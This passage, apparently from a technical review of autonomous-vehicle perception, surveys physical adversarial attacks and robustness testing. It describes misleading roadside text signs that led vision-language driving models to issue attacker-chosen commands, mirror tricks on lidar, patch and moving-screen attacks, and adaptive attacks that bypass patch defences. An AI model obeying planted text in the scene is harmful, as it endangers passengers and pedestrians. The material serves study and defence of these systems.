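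An attacker may not need a laser to fool lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses, which created phantom obstacles or concealed real ones. A wet road deflects pulses through the same physics, but an attacker chooses where the mirrors send them.

### Instructions that a driving model can read

Vision-language models can read text in the scene, which helps a car understand a temporary detour sign but also lets a stranger give the car instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a language model a series of questions about camera images. With GPT-4o, released in 2024, misleading signs produced the attacker's chosen command in about 82% of cases. The rate was just as high on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

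They also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car that should have stopped behind another vehicle. GPT-4o output the command to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the vehicle ahead, 93% with it to the side and 4% without a sign. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the corresponding rates were 54%, 42% and 17%. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision but still treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

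The signs were in plain language, and their wording mattered more than their appearance. Better text recognition would not solve the problem, because a model can read a sign correctly and still be wrong to obey it. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs in new scenes because it read text better. Newer models may be better at judging which signs have authority, but they must still obey genuine temporary signs.

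The weakness also appears outside driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. Patterns without readable words can also mislead such models. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Kong, Yu and colleagues used camouflage to induce wrong driving commands in several models.

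### Tests on four commercial cars

Most published attacks on traffic signs were tested on researchers' own networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three of these attacks on commercially available cars. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States, and did not disclose which results came from which model.

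The cars display the signs they recognise to the driver. Two car models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both, for a total of five pairs of car and sign. The researchers computed each of the three attacks on two public networks, because the manufacturers keep theirs secret. The five pairs, three attacks and two networks gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the altered sign three times for each. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

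| Attack | Success on other networks in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The attack with the best published results never worked. Only two combinations succeeded, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit recognition. The average success rate can therefore be low even when one particular sticker defeats a function every time.

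Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the usual 95% level, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The researchers also tested only on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

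### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Wang and colleagues found that several of the cars keep signs in memory after they are hidden, which may partly explain the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as though the sign were there. They call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign until it passes the sign's location, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

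To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To invent a sign, it has to succeed only once. If $f_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$ and the moments are independent, the chances over a whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i)$$

Suppose there are 20 such moments. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment succeeds over the whole approach with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. An attack that causes a false sign detection with 10% probability at each moment succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

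The same reasoning changes how strong published attacks appear. Against a network whose weights the attacker knew, RP2 hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but Wang and colleagues calculate a success rate of under 7% with memory included. For SIB's method of hiding signs, the rate falls from 87% to 45%. SIB's method of making the network detect signs that aren't there worked in far fewer frames, but its calculated success rate is 88%.

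These calculations assume that the attack succeeds or fails independently at each moment, which is as doubtful here as for fog. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the 90% attack would hide the sign in 90% of approaches rather than 12%. The successful attacks on the commercial car worked in every run, although that car remembered signs.

Speed also affects whether the attack works, because a faster car has fewer chances to recognise the sign. If a car can recognise a sign from 50 metres away and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 22 chances at 5 mph but only about 4 at 30 mph. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding each time, it would hide the sign in 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. An attack that fails on the car-park roof could therefore still work on a street.

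Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because one of the four cars showed no spatial memorisation and all the attacks on it failed as well. Differences between the public networks and the manufacturers' own probably matter at least as much. For a designer, memory is a trade-off, since it protects against hidden signs but lets a single false detection persist.

### When the rest of the software overrules the network

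Other parts of a car's software can also cancel a network's error. Wong and colleagues tested this on TCP, NEAT and Rails, three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in a driving simulator. A driving agent is a complete program that turns sensor data into driving commands. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's image network but nothing about the agent's other parts, and could place one fixed patch on the road.

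Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents, while those designed to steer it did not. The steering patches changed the path that the networks in TCP and NEAT predicted, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS point if the two differ too much. With this rule switched off in TCP, the patch caused a lane violation. NEAT still made the correct turn without the rule, probably because of its controller.

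The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town. The route provides an independent check on where the car should go, but not on whether it should stop for something in the road, which may be why the stopping attacks succeeded. The protection also depends on accurate GPS, and attackers can fake satellite signals.

The researchers made the attacker's task easier by switching off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches. The agents dated from 2021 and 2022 and used cameras without lidar, but a newer test suggests that more recent planners are also vulnerable. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a universal printed-style patch caused the planner DiffusionDrive to come dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9% without the patch. In the detailed results for one recorded drive, the patches caused more collisions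 but never sent a car off the road or the wrong way.

### Attackers that move with the car

A fixed patch stays in view for only a few seconds. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead put a screen on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim car. A rear camera on the lead vehicle films how the victim car responds, and software changes the displayed pattern to correct the victim car's course. The aim is to lead the car to a different destination while it drives normally, so that a passenger who doesn't know the city may not notice.

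In simulation, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving agents, TCP and the vision-language model SimLingo. It succeeded less often on longer routes, falling from 25 of 26 attempts with one intersection to 20 of 26 with three. Some attempts failed only because the simulator crashed. The physical tests used only small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen.

TCP is also one of the agents that resisted fixed steering patches. The moving attack could adapt to the car's response, but the two studies also used different routes and simulator versions, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A GPS rule that defeats a fixed patch may not defeat one that changes.

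Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used simulated pedestrians whose shirts carried a pattern meant to make SimLingo report a stop sign. A single pedestrian never made the car stop. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, stopped it in 5 of 10 runs when they walked alongside it, but never when they stood still. Walking kept the pattern in view for longer.

The evidence that the computed pattern itself mattered is weaker. An ordinary picture without the adversarial changes stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and plain shirts did so in 1 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose SimLingo because it was the only one of 27 available agents that responded properly to stop signs, so the result may not apply to the others.

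### Do these attacks matter in practice?

Sceptics can argue that someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove it, which takes only a wrench and also endangers human drivers. The commercial tests largely support this view for stickers that hide signs. An attacker without access to the manufacturer's neural network would probably need many attempts to make a sticker work, while removing the sign affects every car that relies on its cameras. A car that also has the sign on its map may withstand both attacks.

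One reply is that anyone can copy a pattern once it works, whereas a vandal has to remove every sign separately. This advantage is limited for stickers, because someone still has to put each one up. It is greater for a screen on a moving vehicle, which can pass many cars in a day.

A stronger reply is that these attacks can be concealed. Drivers notice and report a missing stop sign, but an altered sign that still looks normal to people may stay in place for weeks. Infrared light leaves no visible trace, and Burbano and colleagues consider an attacker who shows a message on a display and then deletes it. In either case, investigators might find no explanation for the car's mistake. Readable paper signs are harder to conceal because passers-by can read them too.

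The third reply is that an attack can transfer across a fleet. The commercial tests suggest that a pattern rarely works on another manufacturer's system, but thousands of robotaxis may run the same network. Waymo, for example, recalled 3,791 vehicles over the same response to floodwater. A pattern that reliably stops one of them could probably stop the others. If several manufacturers built on the same vision-language model, a misleading sign might work across all their fleets.

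The comparison with a missing sign also covers only one kind of attack. Removing a sign cannot create an obstacle in lidar data, make a car move towards pedestrians or take a passenger to the wrong address. Nobody has shown that all of these attacks work on a commercial robotaxi, and Zhang and colleagues are right that fooling one component does not guarantee harm. Still, the evidence suggests that manufacturers should worry more about false stops, false obstacles and misleading text than about stickers that hide signs.

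## Testing robustness

Engineers test a network against its written requirement, first under one condition at a time, then under attack, then under combined conditions, and finally in a moving car. One bad result can be enough to show that the network fails the requirement, but showing that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Many test sets contain far fewer independent encounters than their size suggests.

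### The order of the tests

1. **Fix the requirement and the data.** Testers write down the pass mark before they see any results. They also set aside recordings that the developers never used. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against putting images from one recording of a scene in both the training and test data, because the network could then score well by remembering the street.
2. **Test each condition at rising severity.** For fog, testers might lower the visibility from 400 metres to 200, 100 and 50. This shows where performance collapses, which a single pass or fail does not.
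3. **Attack the network** within the limits of the threat model.
4. **Test combinations**, starting with the conditions and attacks that did the most damage separately.
5. **Test the whole vehicle in closed loop**, so that the system's outputs steer the car and change what it sees next.

The last step can expose errors that don't show up in recordings. Suppose a network's planned path points one degree too far to the left. In a recording, each frame shows the original driver's view, so the error never builds up. In a real car at 50 km/h, the same error moves the car sideways by 24 cm every second. After four seconds the car is almost a metre off course, and its cameras may show a view that was rare in the training data. A closed-loop test can also show that an error is harmless. For example, the GPS rule in two simulated driving agents overruled a network that an adversarial patch had fooled.

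### The German traffic-sign procedure

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has worked through much of this sequence for traffic signs. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes a 2020 case study as the office's first investigation of how to test AI reliability in different environments. Berghoff and colleagues, who carried it out, used 12,630 test images of 43 kinds of sign and proceeded as follows:

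1. List the changes that a sign or camera might undergo, and set a limit for each, such as rotation by up to 15 degrees.
2. Take each image that the network classifies correctly, and search within the limit for a change that produces a wrong label.
3. Calculate the robustness score, which is the share of these images for which the search finds no such change.
4. Look for common causes among the failures, such as direct sunlight.
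5. Improve the training data, add more realistic changes to the list and repeat.

The robustness score leaves out images that the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged, so a report has to give the accuracy as well. A network with 97% accuracy and a robustness score of 90% correctly classifies only 87% of all signs under every change tested.

The first brightness test changed the whole image equally, and both networks did well. Real light is uneven, so the researchers then allowed some parts of a sign to become brighter while others became darker, and both networks were much more fragile. They did very badly when the researchers added a single sticker and varied its position, size and angle.

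Combining changes also revealed new failures. The share of signs that passed was 94.7% when the researchers shifted them within the image, 93.0% when they rescaled them and 85.5% when they did both. At most 12.3% of the signs (5.3% + 7.0%) failed either separate test, but 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% failed only when the changes were combined.

The case study measured robustness but did not define how much was enough. Alagarswamy and colleagues addressed this in the follow-up audit. For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the test, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. BSI calls the audit project a first step towards a technical guideline. The industry still has no common protocol. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats standard datasets, measures and test procedures as future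 work.

### Four measures, and what an average hides

Corruption error compares a network's errors with those of a reference network. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of ordinary photographs, $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and the reference is an older network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

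A network with a value below 1 makes fewer errors than the reference, but it may still not be good enough to drive.

The retained share of clean performance is a network's average performance under corruption divided by its performance on unaltered data. It shows how much performance the network loses, but a weak network can still score high. For example, a network that detects 60% of pedestrians in clean images and 57% in corrupted ones retains 95% of its performance.

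The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong under attack, out of those it handled correctly before. Testers have to state whether they counted single frames or a car's whole approach to a sign, since an attack that hides the sign in most frames may still fail over the whole approach.

Of the four measures, testers can compare only the encounter miss rate directly with the pedestrian requirement, because both count whole approaches.

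Averages of any of these measures can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose two networks both detect 95% of pedestrians in clear conditions:

| Detection rate | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 93% | 79% |
| Glare | 92% | 80% |
| Darkness | 91% | 78% |
| Dirty lens | 92% | 81% |
| Fog | 32% | 77% |
| Average | 80% | 79% |
| Retained share | 84% | 83% |

Network C has the better average and the better retained share, but it misses two-thirds of pedestrians in fog. The fog figure may itself be an average. Detection rates of 90%, 50%, 15%, 5% and 0% at five fog densities also average 32%, so the network could detect most pedestrians in light fog and none in the densest. A test report should therefore give a result for every condition at every severity, and the verdict should depend on the worst result within the operational design domain (ODD).

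### Altered stop signs in fog and low sun

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combined altered or partly hidden stop signs with bad weather in the CARLA driving simulator. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five object detectors processed its camera images. The researchers averaged the five confidence scores and required the average to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

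Their first set of 972 scenarios varied five weather and light settings, with the sign in full view or partly hidden. Fog and a low sun did the most damage. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstructions, along with signs whose colour, contrast and texture the researchers had changed. These are some of the cases they describe in detail:

| Stop sign | Conditions | Average confidence at stopping distance | Reliably above 0.75 from |
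|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered | Glare | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Normal, partly behind a tree | Heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Normal, partly behind an ambulance | Clear | Near 0 | About 13 m |

Glare made almost no difference to detection of the altered sign at the stopping distance, but fog and low sun together reduced its already weak detection to almost nothing. Testing the altered sign only in clear weather would not have revealed this. The combined effect also seems worse than expected from the separate results. Multiplying the 0.70 for a normal sign in bad weather by the 0.40 for an altered sign in clear weather gives 0.28, far above the 0.02 in the combined test.

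That comparison is only suggestive, because the two bad-weather cases had different amounts of fog and rain, and one included a tree. The study gives no matching result for a normal sign in the denser fog, so the fog alone may have caused most of the drop. The "glare" case is also odd, because it puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the study elsewhere treats as night. To isolate an interaction between two changes, testers need results with neither change, each change alone, and both together.

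The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, so a carmaker's own network might do better. The results also cannot be used to estimate how often a detector would fail on the road, because the researchers gave every combination in their test grid equal weight, whereas dense fog is rare.

### Why defences pass weak tests

Testing a network with only a weak attack can make it look much safer than it is. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three planning models on live data from an Audi test car. The models predicted the car's path from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane and nearby road users. Without an attack, the average error was below 0.08 metres for all three. A single-step attack increased the error at the end of the path by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. An attack with ten smaller steps, within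 the same limit, often increased it by more than 5 metres and in the worst case by nearly 8.

The attacker in this test altered data inside the car, so the result is only weak evidence about roadside threats. The models' paths were also not used to steer the car. The test still shows how much the choice of attack matters.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if a defence hides the information that the attack needs. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5. A standard attack calculates how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Here it finds no response, so it can't determine which changes to make, and the tester records a success rate of zero.

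An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then move the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56. The defence rounds this to 0.6, so it turns a change of 0.04 into one of 0.1. The defence stopped only one way of searching for the network's weaknesses and did not make the network robust. This is one reason defences that passed their first tests later failed. Berghoff and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had already broken many published defences.

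An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs against the particular defence. Some defences against patches, for example, look for suspicious areas of an image and erase them. An adaptive attacker searches for a patch $p$ that fools the network and also looks innocent to the defence:

$$\max_p\;\Big[\ell\big(h(A(x,p)),y\big)-\lambda\,s\big(A(x,p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A(x,p)$ is the scene with the patch in it, $s$ is the defence's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding suspicion. If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker can average over many of them.

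*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 object detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. Defences that used complex or random models resisted these attacks relatively well, but they may only be harder to attack with current methods rather than more secure. The benchmark also found that a defence's accuracy at locating patches was a poor guide to how well it protected the detector, so testers should measure directly whether the network still detects pedestrians.

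### What an adversarial evaluation must disclose

A reader can judge an attack result only with enough detail to tell whether the attacker made a serious attempt:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, knowledge and access | A defence may work only while it is secret |
| The size of the permitted change, with units | A limit of 0.3 means different things on different scales |
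| The method, number of steps and number of restarts | A short search may miss a weakness |
| How the attack accounts for the defence | A standard attack may be unable to search |
| Performance without an attack, defence switched on | A defence may work by making the network worse |
| Every attempt, including failures and crashes | Selected examples reveal nothing about rates |
| Whether the test was digital, printed or in a moving car | Many digital attacks fail on the road |

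In the German audit, for example, the attack reduced accuracy to 21% with a "perturbation budget of 0.3". Alagarswamy and colleagues do not state the pixel scale or the number of attack steps in their description of the test. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the attack could change each by 30% of the full range, which would be easy to see. An ordinary network's accuracy usually falls close to 0% under such a large change, so a longer search might have lowered it further. The network failed the audit anyway, but the missing details would have mattered a great deal if it had passed.

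Testers can also check the attack. If the limit on how much the attacker can change an image is high enough, the network's accuracy should fall to almost nothing, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If either check fails, the attack is probably broken.

### How many encounters are enough

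Suppose a system has a true miss rate of $p$ and testers observe $n$ independent encounters. The probability of no misses is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show a miss rate below 10⁻⁴, the limit for fog if it used up the whole illustrative error budget, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The stricter fog requirement of 2.5 misses per 100,000 takes 120,000. If any misses occur, the test has to be longer:

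| Misses observed | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

Testers have to choose the length of the test and the permitted number of misses in advance. If they extend the test after each miss until the system passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds. A system that only just meets the requirement will usually fail the test. Even a system with a true miss rate of 3 in 100,000, less than a third of the 10⁻⁴ limit, has only a 41% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss.

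In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within about 20% would require observing roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

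The first figure is now within reach, since Waymo alone has passed 200 million driverless miles. But Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, and each change to a network weakens the case for counting earlier miles. Deaths are also too rare to guide a network's development.

Counting encounters provides evidence much sooner. If a car meets a relevant pedestrian every 10 km and 1% of these meetings occur in fog, it collects 30,000 foggy encounters in 30 million km, or about 19 million miles. But testers have to know about every pedestrian the system missed. The car's log will not contain a person whom none of its sensors detected, so testers need an independent record, such as one made by extra sensors or by people checking the recordings.

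### When encounters are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that the n encounters are independent, but many encounters share a cause of failure. The 26 frames from one approach to a pedestrian count as a single encounter. Aher's 600 corrupted clips come from ten recordings, so for many purposes they are closer to ten trials than to 600.

If testers collect encounters in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent encounters is

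$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 30,000 foggy encounters come from 300 mornings, with 100 on each. If outcomes on the same morning have a correlation of 0.1, the encounters provide as much information as about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If each morning's encounters always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be 300 trials, and the bound would be 1%.

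Testers can't estimate this correlation from a test with no misses, but they can look at a measurement that varies between encounters, such as the distance at which the system first reported the pedestrian. If the short distances cluster on the same mornings, the encounters are probably not independent. Driving on more mornings in more places is usually better than collecting more encounters each morning.

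Rail researchers have tried to make testing easier by combining several detectors, because directly measuring a very small error rate would take too many images. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) consider a driverless freight train that is allowed to miss at most one obstacle in ten million hours. They combine three modules, each with two detection channels, and the train treats the track as clear only if all of them agree. If the six channels were independent and each missed 4% of obstacles, they would all miss the same obstacle about four times in a billion.

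A 4% error rate is much easier to test. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate that measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence would take about 370,000 images. They doubt that this is enough, because random images might never exercise some parts of the network. Instead, they sort images into classes by how the network processes them, and require every test batch to include every known class. In their example, this takes five batches of 90,000 images. If those 450,000 images reveal no new class, any undiscovered class should account for no more than about one image in 100,000. The 3/n rule gives a similar figure, 1 in 150,000.

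Peleska and colleagues had to invent the inputs to this example because no public dataset of real railway obstacles existed. The plan also depends on the channels failing independently, which Gleirscher and colleagues say needs its own statistical test. If the channels' errors were as correlated as those of the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles would miss the same obstacle 2.5% of the time, instead of 0.16% if they failed independently.

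### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

Importance sampling means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting the result for how often they do occur. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 takes place in dense fog, and the system misses 5% of pedestrians there and none elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is 5 in 100,000. Testers who sampled ordinary driving would need about 400,000 encounters to observe 20 misses. If they tested only in dense fog, they would need about 400, and would multiply the measured miss rate by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate.

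In general, if $f(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs on the road, $q(x)$ is how often testers choose it, and $m_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

This approach reduces the amount of testing only if testers know which conditions cause failures. Testing only in dense fog would not reveal that the system also misses pedestrians in low sun, so testers should include some ordinary driving. They also need to know how common fog is, as they do for the error budget.

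Testers can also estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer runs by saving simulated situations and restarting from them. Suppose that in one of every 100 simulated approaches, the system has still not detected a pedestrian at 40 metres. Testers save those moments and run each one many times with different random details. If one in 100 of these runs reaches 30 metres without a detection, and one in 100 runs restarted from there ends in a collision, the overall probability is one in a million. About 3,000 runs give a rough estimate, while direct simulation would need several million. This method works only if the details that decide the outcome can still change after the restart. If the network never detects a pedestrian wearing a particular coat, every restart from a scene with that coat will repeat the same failure.

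### How far to trust a simulator

Simulation lets testers run many encounters with little effort, but the results are useful only if the network behaves similarly on the road. To measure the difference, testers can record a real car approaching a pedestrian, rebuild the scene in the simulator with the same camera position, weather and objects, and run the same network on the recording and the simulation. They then compare when the network detected the pedestrian in each, rather than how realistic the simulated images look to a person.

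Vassilev and colleagues matched their simulated camera to a real one and made two runs in a human-driven test car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, the detectors' average confidence rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. At 25 mph, confidence was near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and rose above 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

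Similar drops and delays had appeared in the simulator, and the researchers conclude that the simulation accurately reflects real conditions. That conclusion is too broad for two road runs with no matching simulated approaches. The runs show that the same kinds of failure occur on the road, but not that they occur at the same rate or distance. The researchers also list important differences between the simulator and real conditions, including CARLA's simplified weather and its lack of motion blur at speed.

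The 25 mph run also revealed a problem with using several networks to check one another. None of the five detectors detected the sign, so a test based only on disagreement between them would have counted the result as reliable.

The 3/n rule also applies to the gap between simulator and road. A miss on the road is either one that the simulator would have reproduced or one that it would not, so

$$P_{\text{road}} \le P_{\text{simulator}} + P(\text{miss on the road, detection in the simulator})$$

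If testers compare 300 independent pairs of real and simulated encounters and the simulator reproduces every road miss, the last term could still be as high as 1%. This comparison alone would not support a miss rate below 1%, even if the system missed no one in a billion simulated encounters. To reach 10⁻⁴ this way, testers would need about 30,000 matched pairs, as many encounters as a direct road test would require. They can reduce that number by choosing more pairs from dangerous conditions and weighting the results. Without such evidence, simulation is better for finding failures and comparing versions of a network than for proving that misses are rare.

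## Training for changing conditions

Engineers can often improve a network that fails in fog or snow by changing its training data. Adding varied real recordings of the condition is the most dependable method, but these take a long time to collect and label. Simulated and generated weather data takes less time and effort to produce, and training on it now improves results in real rain and fog, though often by less than in tests on simulated weather.

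### Collecting and finding the right data

A collection plan starts from the list of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) and sets a minimum amount of data for each. If a car encountered a pedestrian in fog once every 1,000 km of ordinary driving, collecting 10,000 such encounters would take 10 million km. Sending cars out only on foggy mornings would cut that to 100,000 km.

As in testing, many encounters from one place add little variety. If all 10,000 fog encounters come from one valley, the network may learn features of that valley rather than of fog. Engineers can guard against this by also setting a minimum number of separate places and days for each condition.

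Companies with large fleets have more recordings than they can label, so they search for rare or difficult scenes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset, describes sorting driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones and debris on the road. Rules and language models then pick out the unusual scenes. The rules rely on labels produced by software, so they may overlook a pedestrian whom that software missed.

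Engineers can also search for scenes by meaning, using a text description or an example picture. *SearchAD* (2026) provides a dataset for measuring how well such searches find rare objects. It describes large-scale collection from customers' cars as infeasible without a filter that selects the wanted scenes.

Another method ranks scenes by how unusual their contents are. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) gives each element $e$ of a scene a rarity score:

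$$r(e)=\log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With 200,000 scenes and $\alpha = 1$, an object that appears in half of them scores 0.7, and one that appears in only 20 scores 9.2. The method adds up the scores in each image and corrects for the number of objects, so that a crowded but ordinary street doesn't rank first. Rarity is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a network may detect a rare ice-cream van easily but miss a common grey coat at dusk.

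Tsujimoto (2025) measured the effect of data mining with a fixed amount of labelled data in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*. Software searched the camera images in the nuScenes driving dataset for bicycles and motorcycles, and a lidar detector then trained on the selected scenes. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. mAP is the mean over all object types.

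| Training data | mAP | Bicycles | Motorcycles | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 43.3 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 59.7 |
| Random 10% plus mined 10% | 44.7 | 11.2 | 34.6 | 58.1 |
| Full dataset | 56.3 | 37.4 | 55.3 | 66.2 |

Mining improved results on the objects it targeted, although results on buses got slightly worse. Labelling the full dataset helped far more, so mining is useful when the labelling budget is limited, but it doesn't replace more data.

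### Giving rare conditions more weight

Even when the data contains fog, training may largely ignore it. Suppose 1% of the training images show fog, and the network's average loss on them is five times its loss on the rest. The first fraction below is fog's share of the total loss. The second is its share after engineers oversample fog by showing each foggy image ten times as often:

$$\frac{0.01\times 5}{0.01\times 5+0.99\times 1}\approx 4.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.10\times 5}{0.10\times 5+0.99\times 1}\approx 33.6\%$$

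Oversampling requires almost no extra resources, but it can make the network worse in clear weather. If the total amount of training stays the same, the share of clear images in training falls from 99% to 91%. The network may also learn to classify faint grey shapes as pedestrians, which is useful in fog but causes false alarms on a clear day. Because the same foggy images recur so often, the network may memorise them.

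A slightly higher miss rate in clear weather can cancel the benefit of a lower one in fog. In the illustrative error budget, 1% of encounters happen in fog and 69% in clear daylight. Halving the miss rate in fog from 50 to 25 per million prevents 0.25 misses per million encounters overall. Raising the miss rate in clear daylight by 0.36 per million would add as many.

Instead of choosing the weights by hand, engineers can train for whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. This is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, such as fog or darkness, the aim is to find the network $h$ that achieves

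$$\min_h\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(h(x),\,y)\big]$$

Once the network has improved enough in fog, another group has the highest loss and training concentrates on that one.

The best-known evidence comes from outside driving. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs had water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed a waterbird on land. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% for the worst group. Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights in the network raised accuracy for the worst group to 84.6% and lowered the average to 96.6%.

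Group DRO needed the penalty to improve on ordinary training in a second test, which involved classifying celebrities' hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group was 86.7% with the penalty and 41.1% without it, the same as with ordinary training. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, including those in the worst group, which leaves no high loss for group DRO to reduce. The penalty prevents this, as does stopping training early.

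Group DRO can also waste training on a group whose loss cannot be reduced. If the fog is so dense that no sensor can detect the pedestrian, that group will keep the highest loss however long training continues. Engineers should remove such examples, which belong outside the ODD. The examples in a group may also not represent it well, for instance if all the fog data comes from three mornings. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends the method to account for this uncertainty.

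### Altered images and real weather

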